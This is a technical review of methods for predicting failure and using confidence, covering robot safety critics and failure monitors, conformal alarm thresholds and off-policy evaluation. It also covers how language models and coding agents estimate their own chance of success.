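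## Do monitors trained on recorded outcomes do better, and how are they checked without replays?

Monitors trained on recorded outcomes predict failures on new tasks better than chance. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared such monitors on simulated and real robot arms in six settings. On tasks left out of training, the best monitor in each setting gave a failed episode a higher risk score than a successful one 68 to 86% of the time. But nobody appears to have audited these monitors state by state, as Prasad did with risk heads. Even a monitor that predicts failures well may not help anyone prevent them.

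### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that predicts the probability of failure rather than the return. It usually learns by bootstrapping, like a risk head. Let $c$ be 1 if a step ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The critic's estimate $F$ for action $a$ in state $x$ then has to satisfy

$$F(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c + (1-c)\,\gamma F(X',A')\big].$$

In an early example, *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), an agent learned a critic on one task and then used it to avoid risky actions while learning a related one.

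An agent that uses a critic to choose actions tends to pick those whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose three actions each have a 10% chance of failure, and the critic predicts 2%, 10% and 18%. The predictions are correct on average, but the agent takes the action rated at 2%. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues therefore trained their critic to overestimate the chance of failure in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020). This protects the agent during exploration, but an engineer can no longer read the critic's output as a probability.

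Discounting also distorts the estimate. If every step carries a 1% risk of failure and γ is 0.99, the formula gives an $F$ of about 50%. The true probability of failure is 10% over ten steps, 63% over 100 steps and 100% in the long run. The critic's 50% matches the true probability only at an arbitrary horizon of 69 steps. Without discounting, $F$ would be 100% in every state, which is correct but useless for comparing states.

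Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, criticise learned critics for this kind of mismatch with the true probability of staying safe. Their alternative separates the safety of a policy from the safety of a state. For a fixed policy and a large number of steps $t$, they show that

$$P(\text{no failure within } t \text{ steps from } x) \approx k\,\phi(x)\,\lambda^t,$$

where $k$ is a constant. The number $\lambda$ is the chance of surviving one more step in the long run, and it is the same wherever the agent starts. The function $\phi$ compares starting states. If $\phi$ is twice as high in one state as in another, an agent that starts there is twice as likely to be still running after a long time.

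The approximation requires that the agent can get from any safe state to any other. It also describes only the long run, so it seems poorly suited to predicting a fall in the next half-second. In simulated control tasks, Jang and colleagues report safety and performance comparable to existing methods, so the closer link to the true probability hasn't yet clearly improved results.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) instead trains a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will avoid failure for a fixed number of steps. A horizon of 25 steps (half a second) worked best. The critic learns mainly from labels that record what happened over those steps, so it depends much less on its own earlier predictions. It averages the most pessimistic predictions from five networks. If the predicted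 safety would drop too far, a filter changes the robot's action by the smallest amount that should prevent this.

They trained the critic on flat ground and tested it with stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground. The table compares it with SafeFall, an earlier predictor of falls in humanoid robots.

| | Flat, new critic | Flat, SafeFall | Uneven, new critic | Uneven, SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
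| Accuracy | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Steps of warning before a failure | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The first three rows are inconsistent. A predictor that is wrong about 8% of unsafe episodes and 7% of safe ones must have an accuracy of at least 92%. Even if both percentages are shares of all episodes, the accuracy should be about 85%. This makes the published 62% hard to interpret. Even without the inconsistency, it would be hard to judge without knowing how many episodes were unsafe, because a predictor that always predicts "safe" is right 62% of the time if 62% of episodes are safe.

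The robot's behaviour is better evidence. Ju and colleagues trained one robot with each predictor, using the same kind of filter. The two robots did about equally well when random noise disturbed their actions, but the one with the new critic succeeded more often when pushed, especially on uneven ground. Extending the horizon from 25 steps to 50 made the critic harder to train and often too cautious, and the robot tended to do worse.

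### Learning from labelled episodes

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the microwave". These models typically succeed only 30 to 60% of the time on tasks they weren't trained on, according to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a failure detector, also called SAFE, that works on tasks it wasn't trained on.

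1. The robot attempts several tasks many times, and the system records the model's internal activations at each step.
2. Someone labels each whole episode as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong.
3. A small network learns to turn the activations so far into a risk score. Training raises the score at every step of a failed episode and lowers it at every step of a successful one.
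4. The developers test the detector on tasks left out of training.

Step 3 raises the score even for the early part of a failed episode, when the robot may have been doing well. The network should still be able to learn the probability of failure. If 30% of the episodes that pass through some situation end in failure, 30% of the labels for that situation are failures, and a network that learns to predict the labels should settle near 0.3. This applies to only one of SAFE's two versions, because the other adds up its scores over the episode, so its output isn't a probability.

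Across four combinations of robot model and simulator, the two versions of SAFE had average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on new tasks. Simply measuring whether the activations were closer to those of past failures or past successes gave 0.74, so most of the useful information was easy to find in the activations. The robot model's own certainty about its actions gave 0.54 to 0.62. In two of the four combinations, methods that sampled ten actions and measured how much they disagreed did slightly better than SAFE, but the extra sampling slows the robot down.

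The length of an episode can make a detector look better than it is. In the simulated tasks, an episode ends when the robot succeeds but otherwise runs until the time limit. A score that adds up over time would therefore be higher for failures even if it counted only the seconds elapsed. To prevent this, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compare all attempts at a task only up to the length of the shortest one, a method they credit to SAFE.

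### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference calibration, the method of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, uses the same labelled episodes but trains the network to match its own prediction for the next step at every step except the last, where the target is the recorded outcome.

Suppose 20 episodes reach a point where the robot is holding a mug, and 12 of them succeed. In two of the 20, the mug started on its side, and both succeeded. Training directly on the outcomes predicts a 100% chance of success for a mug on its side. Temporal-difference training gives that starting position the value of the next situation, which is 60%. The 60% estimate is better if the chance of success depends only on having grasped the mug, because it uses 20 episodes instead of two, but it is worse if mugs picked up from their sides are easier to place.

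This is the same bootstrapping that risk heads use, but the robot's policy never changes during training, and the target doesn't involve picking the action that looks best. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also prove that the forecast with the lowest possible Brier score is the true probability of success given everything that has happened so far. The method therefore has the right target, but the proof doesn't show that a network trained on a few hundred episodes will learn it.

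They tested the method on four publicly available robot models, using 21 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets. The table shows the best result of each kind on the test tasks. The constant forecast always predicts a model's average success rate $p$, which gives a Brier score of roughly $p(1-p)$.

| Robot model and setting | Brier, constant forecast | Brier, direct training | Brier, temporal difference | AUROC, direct training | AUROC, temporal difference |
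|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.25 | 0.164 | 0.153 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.09 | 0.152 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| π₀-FAST, simulation | 0.24 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π₀-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.215 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| π₀, simulation | 0.15 | 0.137 | 0.097 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Most of the monitors in the table clearly beat the constant forecast, which always predicts the average, but on the Franka arm the directly trained monitor barely did. For UniVLA, which succeeds 91% of the time, even the best monitor seems to have done no better than the constant forecast, possibly because training gives extra weight to the rarer outcome. If failures are 10% of episodes and count nine times as much as successes, a network learns to output 50% when the risk is 10%. Recalibration could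 correct this.

Temporal-difference training seems to improve the estimates' calibration more than their ability to separate failures from successes. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained the same types of network with this method and with SAFE's original one, giving 17 comparisons on test tasks. Temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in 15 of them but AUROC in only eight. AUROC rose for all five networks that used only the robot model's action probabilities and fell for all six of the simplest networks that used its activations. Tuning may explain part of this pattern, because the researchers chose settings by AUROC for SAFE's original training and by Brier score for temporal-difference training.

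The results also correct a conclusion in *SAFE*, which found that a robot model's action probabilities predict failure poorly. They did so here too when used directly, but networks trained on recorded outcomes to interpret them reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.83 on test tasks. This matters to anyone who rents a robot model and can see its outputs but not its internal activations.

### What held-out episodes can show

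All of these scores come from episodes held out of the monitor's training. This check needs no simulator, but each situation has only one outcome, so an engineer can test the forecasts only in groups, where errors can cancel out.

Episodes from the same task also tend to be similar. The 150 simulated test episodes in each division come from only three tasks, and the results depend heavily on which three are used. For one version of SAFE with π₀, AUROC averaged 0.65 across the divisions, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

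Some tasks are also harder than others, and a monitor can get a good AUROC by giving every attempt at a hard task a high risk score, even if it can't detect a failure such as a dropped mug. The Franka data rule this out because they contain 30 successes and 30 failures for every task. AUROC was lower there than in any other setting, which suggests that task difficulty may explain some of the higher AUROCs elsewhere, although real robots may also be harder to monitor than simulated ones. Calculating AUROC within each task would give a fairer comparison.

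A monitor that passes these tests may still fail in a new setting. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained one on OpenVLA's simulated tasks and used it on the real WidowX arm. Its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.41, compared with 0.73 and 0.19 for a monitor of the same type trained on that arm. Always forecasting 50% would have given a better Brier score, 0.25.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

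Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. SAFE and Francis-Meretzki et al. both use conformal prediction to set it from recorded successes.

1. Collect 99 successful episodes that the monitor didn't train on, and note the highest risk score in each.
2. Sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest, and use the 90th as the threshold.
3. Raise an alarm whenever the score in a new episode goes above it.

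If the new episode succeeds under the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 10%. Both detectors vary the threshold over the course of an episode, but the guarantee has the same form.

The guarantee holds even for a monitor that assigns random scores. Its alarm would go off in 10% of successful episodes and about 10% of failures, so about 90% of failures would pass without a warning. The share of failures a monitor catches depends on how informative its scores are, and measuring that share requires recorded failures.

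The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that an alarm is correct. Both papers describe an alarm as indicating failure with a "nominal confidence" of one minus the false-alarm rate, which would be 90% here. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes fail, and the monitor catches six of them but also raises false alarms on nine of the 90 successes. Only six of its 15 alarms, or 40%, are correct.

A 10% false-alarm rate is an average over episodes and doesn't apply to any single state. The rate could be 5% on nine tasks and 55% on a tenth. An operator who worked only on the tenth task would probably switch the monitor off.

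The requirement of similar conditions is easy to break. *SAFE* sets its threshold on familiar tasks and then tests the detector on new ones, so the guarantee no longer applies and the detector has to be judged by its measured error rates. The paper also compares when each alarm came with when a person judged that the robot had failed or needed help. Some alarms came early enough for someone to step in. In two examples with a real robot, though, the alarm was correct but came too late to prevent the mistake, after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

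Alarms can also make a monitor harder to check once it is in use. If every alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the episode would have succeeded. The records then contain outcomes only for episodes without an alarm.

### Trying the advice

A direct way to test advice is to run the system with and without it. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues did this with OpenVLA on three simulated tasks that weren't in the predictor's training data. At each step, OpenVLA proposed ten actions, a simulator computed what the robot's camera would show after each one, and the robot took the action with the highest predicted chance of success. This raised the success rate to 55%, compared with 50% when using a predictor trained directly on outcomes.

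It isn't clear how large the improvement was. It is given as 15% in the paper's introduction and 13% in the results section, and either figure could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Without advice, OpenVLA succeeded in 40 or 42% of attempts if the figures are percentage points, or about 48 or 49% if they are relative. Each method was tested in 450 attempts. If these were independent, chance alone would almost never produce a difference of 13 points, but it could plausibly produce a difference of six points.

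The advice also did better than a rule that chose the action OpenVLA was most certain about, so the recorded outcomes added useful information. When the robot considered alternatives only if the predicted risk was high, it needed almost half as much extra computation, and the success rate dropped only slightly. But the test relied on a simulator to preview each action. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and errors in that model could make the advice worse.

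### Estimating from logged data

Sometimes it is too dangerous to try new advice before knowing whether it works. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from episodes recorded under an old one. A standard method gives more weight to the episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, $b$ gives the old policy's probability for each recorded action and $\pi$ gives the new policy's, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

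$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t})}.$$

Suppose a car braked in half of all flagged situations, at random, and the advice is always to brake. If each episode contains one flagged situation, the episodes with braking count twice and the others don't count. If each episode contains ten, the car brakes all ten times in only about one episode in 1,024, and that episode counts 1,024 times. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends on very few episodes.

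An agent that always makes the mean-greedy choice leaves no evidence about the actions it rejects. A little random exploration solves this in principle. If the agent picks at random among five actions 5% of the time, it takes each rejected action 1% of the time, and each such choice multiplies an episode's weight by 100.

The method also requires that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. This usually holds for a software agent, because an engineer can log its inputs and action probabilities. It is much harder to ensure when people made the decisions.

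### Dead ends in intensive care

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) applied distributional reinforcement learning to hospital records in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They call a patient's condition a dead end if the patient will die no matter which treatment doctors choose. Their method, distributional dead-end discovery, predicts a distribution of outcomes for each treatment and uses the worst part of that distribution to flag patients who are at or near a dead end. It gave warnings an average of about 10 hours earlier than previous methods and increased detection by 20%.

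These results are evidence that the flags predict death, but much weaker evidence that a different treatment would have saved anyone, because doctors give stronger treatments to sicker patients. Suppose a drug has no effect, and doctors give it to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones. Half of the severely ill patients die, and a tenth of the mildly ill.

| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | Deaths |
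|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 80, of whom 40 die | 20, of whom 2 die | 42 of 100 |
| Did not receive it | 20, of whom 10 die | 80, of whom 8 die | 18 of 100 |

If the records don't show how ill each patient was, the drug appears to more than double the death rate. A model trained on these records would correctly predict more deaths among patients who received the drug, but doctors who used its predictions to choose treatments would avoid a harmless drug. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the mistake, because their records would show the same pattern.

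By definition, no advice can help a patient who is already in a dead end, just as neither action mattered in the doomed states in *Breakout*. An early flag could still give doctors time to act before the patient reaches that point, but showing that it does requires comparing patients whose doctors acted on the flag with similar patients whose doctors did not.

### Following the advice at random

When an alarm first goes off in an episode, the system tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the advice or carry on as usual, and records the outcome either way. Randomisation makes the two groups of episodes similar without anyone having to record every relevant detail, so any difference in failure rates beyond chance must come from following the advice.

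This needs no restarts, but it can take many episodes. If 20% of flagged episodes fail without the advice and 10% fail with it, a standard calculation shows that each group needs about 200 flagged episodes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one episode in 20 is flagged, the system has to run for about 8,000 episodes to collect those 400.

To test whether the alarm adds anything, the system can also toss the coin at some moments without an alarm. If the advice prevents just as many failures at those moments, the benefit comes from general caution, not from the monitor.

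Even a successful trial measures only the average effect over all alarms. Failures could drop from 20% to 10% overall even if the advice causes accidents in some situations, and a single coin toss per situation can't identify which ones. Ignoring credible warnings at random may also be unacceptable in a hospital or on a public road. A trial there can instead compare two responses that experts consider equally reasonable, such as calling a doctor immediately or repeating a measurement first.

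## Can a language model's stated confidence guide its actions?

A language model's stated confidence can help it choose which questions to answer. Models that skip the questions they are least confident about get more of the remaining questions right than they would by skipping at random. The evidence is scarcer and less favourable for longer tasks, where an agent has to decide whether to start, continue or ask for help.

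### Three signals of confidence

A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The first signal comes from these probabilities. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, take their geometric mean over a whole response of $n$ tokens,

$$\left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n},$$

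so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.71. This measures how predictable the wording was, so a correct answer in unusual words can get a low score.

The second signal is stated confidence. The model either writes a number, such as 80%, or uses words such as "probably", which a second model converts into a number.

The third measure of confidence is agreement among repeated answers. If a model answers a question ten times and gives the same answer seven times, its confidence in that answer is 70%. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has 100% confidence in it.

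All three signals concern a single answer or attempt, while a risk head predicts the outcomes of every available action. Suppose a coding agent is 80% confident that a command is right. It should probably run the command if a mistake would only produce an error message, but not if a mistake would delete a database. Its confidence is the same in both cases, so someone has to specify how bad each mistake would be. The signals also don't show whether a person or another model would do better.

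### Answer or abstain

Tao and colleagues compared 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's calibration error and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Across models, the calibration of confidence stated in words was almost unrelated to how well a model could choose which questions to skip. The relationship was generally weak for token probabilities and stated numbers too.

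Confidence expressed in words had the best average results on both measures, but this may be partly an artefact. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the second model tended to rate those responses as uncertain. Because many of those responses were also wrong, the low ratings raised the AUROC without showing that the small models could recognise their own mistakes.

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, measured what abstaining achieves. They tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 4,199 multiple-choice questions and ranked the questions by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options,

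$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The researchers also tried a form of repeated answering, in which the model saw each question again with the options reordered. The score was the probability it then gave to its original answer.

| Questions answered | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
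| All | 49.6% | 67.9% |
| Most certain 80%, by entropy | 53.7% | 75.0% |
| Most certain half, by entropy | 62.3% | 85.5% |
| Most certain half, by repeated answering | 66.2% | 88.4% |

If the smaller model skipped half the questions at random, its accuracy would stay at about 49.6%. Using entropy to choose which questions to skip raises accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, but the model still gets more than a third of its most certain answers wrong.

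Recalibration greatly improved the smaller model's probabilities. The raw probability of its chosen option had a calibration error of 0.181. Khan and T used a separate set of questions to fit a curve that converts entropy into a probability of being right, which cut the error to 0.032. The curve always gives a higher probability to a question with lower entropy, so the most certain half contains the same questions as before, and accuracy on it stays at 62.3%. Only a different signal, such as repeated answering, can change which questions the model skips.

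Recalibration would still matter with a fixed threshold, because the raw probabilities were too high and a model using them would answer too often.

### Passing a question on

A model can hand a question to a more capable model instead of abstaining. Khan and T simulated this by sending the smaller model's least certain 20% of questions to the larger model. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.9%, but sending a random 20% would have raised it to 53.0%.

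Selecting questions by entropy is only slightly better than selecting them at random, because the questions a model is uncertain about are often hard for the larger model too. For every 100 questions passed on, the larger model added about 22 right answers when they were selected by entropy and about 18 when they were selected at random. A system should pass on the questions that the other model would answer better, and its own uncertainty is only a rough guide to which ones those are.

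Using repeated answering to choose which questions to pass on worked better, reaching 56.7%. But reading every question twice takes extra computation. If the system spent that computation on the larger model instead, it could pass on 51% of questions, chosen by entropy, and reach 61.3%.

### Do people choose better when they see the model's confidence?

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A person sees the target pattern and describes the pieces to an AI model, which sees the 24 available pieces and places them. The person can't see the board, so a vague instruction such as "the pink piece" can easily lead to a mistake.

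In one study, 210 participants saw recorded moves by GPT-4.1, only about 36% of which were right. Participants rated how confident the model sounded and how likely each move was to be right. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions, two of which added expressions of uncertainty, or hedges, to some messages.

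| What participants saw | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the piece | 85.7 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on moves known to be wrong | 58.5 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 83.3 | 65% | 30% |

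The two kinds of hedges made the model sound about equally unsure, but only one clearly improved people's choices. The researchers had used the correct answers to place the helpful hedges, which no real system could do, and had put them on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did not clearly help. The published figures imply that about 54% of decisions were good with these hedges and 56% with the description alone, counting a decision as good if it accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one. When the model hedged on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

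However, the signal tested here was very poor. Of the moves the model's uncertainty marked for a hedge, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so people who took these hedges seriously could hardly have chosen better. The result doesn't show that people would ignore or misuse an informative signal, and the hedges placed using the correct answers suggest that they wouldn't.

The model's apparent confidence also poorly predicted how well people chose. People accepted far fewer wrong moves when they were given a description of the piece or a view of the board, even though the model sounded about as confident as it did without them. Both gave people something to check for themselves. However, participants were judging recorded moves and might behave differently in a live task, where checking takes time.

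The model can also ask the person for help. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions to three models, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5 16.7% and GPT-5.5 6.2%. GPT-5 asked about 22% of the instructions that had led to a mistake in the original recordings and 11% of the others, so its questions were somewhat related to real difficulty.

But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, all three models made many more mistakes, and their uncertainty hardly increased. The models often put most of their confidence in one of the look-alikes, so a rule of asking only when unsure would miss many of these errors.

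### Taking or declining a job

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models can act on predictions of their own success. The researchers offered models a series of nine programming jobs. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Success earned $1, failure cost $1 and declining cost nothing. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

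The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. If it accepts a share $a$ of the jobs it can do and a share $b$ of those it can't, its average profit per job is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

Accepting everything makes both shares 1, so the profit is zero. Declining at random also gives zero, however often the model declines, because $a$ and $b$ are then equal. A model that accepts 65% of the jobs it can do and 35% of the others takes half of all jobs and earns 15 cents per job. Any reliable profit therefore means the model did better than it would have by declining equally often at random.

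Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 passed this test, and their profits rose considerably over the nine jobs. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and made roughly zero profit. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 series of jobs, so the difference is probably not due to luck.

The successful models barely improved at distinguishing jobs they could do from jobs they couldn't. They earned more mainly because they declined more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer. As the formula shows, declining more can't produce a profit by itself. These models must therefore already have had some ability to rank the jobs, which a model can't benefit from if it accepts nearly everything.

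All the models remained overconfident. Even after several failures, their average predicted chance of success was above 50%. Their decisions were roughly consistent with those predictions, so the main problem was the predictions and not a failure to act on them.

The jobs were short Python tasks, and the researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning so they couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances. The models also got immediate feedback on each job they accepted, which an agent working on a long project may not get.

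### Predicting success on long tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested predictions of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted the task, and another copy estimated the first copy's chance of success before the attempt and after seeing the finished code. In a third version, the second copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

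| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The models are clearly overconfident, but the differences in AUROC are uncertain because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex's first estimate, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75. It is still surprising that seeing the finished code didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code made the second copy less critical.

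Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for working and failed code, so it did little to help distinguish them. The other two models' estimates fell more for failed code than for working code, though this could be chance.

A rule that automatically accepts code when the estimate is at least 70% would, across the three models, let through 72% of the failed attempts after an ordinary review and 45% after a search for bugs. The low AUROCs suggest that the rule would not accept working code much more often than failed code. Kaddour and colleagues didn't test whether acting on the estimates improved results.

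Estimates made during a task were also a poor basis for stopping. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimated chance of success fell from 58% at the quarter mark to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell at least as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Stopping the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have ended many attempts that were going to succeed.

Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, an older set of software problems. Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. At first, this made their estimates better at separating successes from failures, because confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve. Confidence then rose on the other tasks too, and the improvement disappeared. If these estimates are useful at all for deciding when to stop an attempt, they are probably useful in the early steps.

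### Training an agent to predict its outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, to state its chance of success at every step. The training reward was higher when the stated chance was closer to the final outcome, as with the robot monitors described earlier. Hathidara tested the model in two text-based game environments and a simulated online shop.

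| | ALFWorld (game) | TextWorld (game) | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AUROC after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| AUROC of step number and response length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In both games, a simple count predicted success better than the trained confidence did (last row). But step number and length did not explain all of the improvement from training. After Hathidara removed their effect, AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training.

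In live ALFWorld runs, the trained agent's confidence was also better than the untrained agent's for selecting which tasks or steps to carry out, and training didn't reduce its overall success rate. The trained agent's confidence indicated from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such confidence could help an agent decide whether to decline a task or ask for help at the start, but would be a weak guide to when to abandon an attempt and try again.

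### Would newer models do better?

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.5 for the puzzle, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for long tasks, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the jobs. Developers have since released more capable models, which probably aren't overconfident by the same amount. An agent that predicts 73% success and achieves 35% is 38 points too confident. If a later version made the same prediction but succeeded 70% of the time, the gap would shrink to 3 points, even if the agent were no better at predicting which tasks it would fail.

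Ranking ability doesn't improve automatically in this way. On short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that newer Claude models were better at predicting which ones they could solve, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. On the longer tasks, models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it. The job experiment would be the best one to repeat with newer agents and longer tasks, because an agent can profit there only if it chooses tasks better than chance, however often it succeeds overall.
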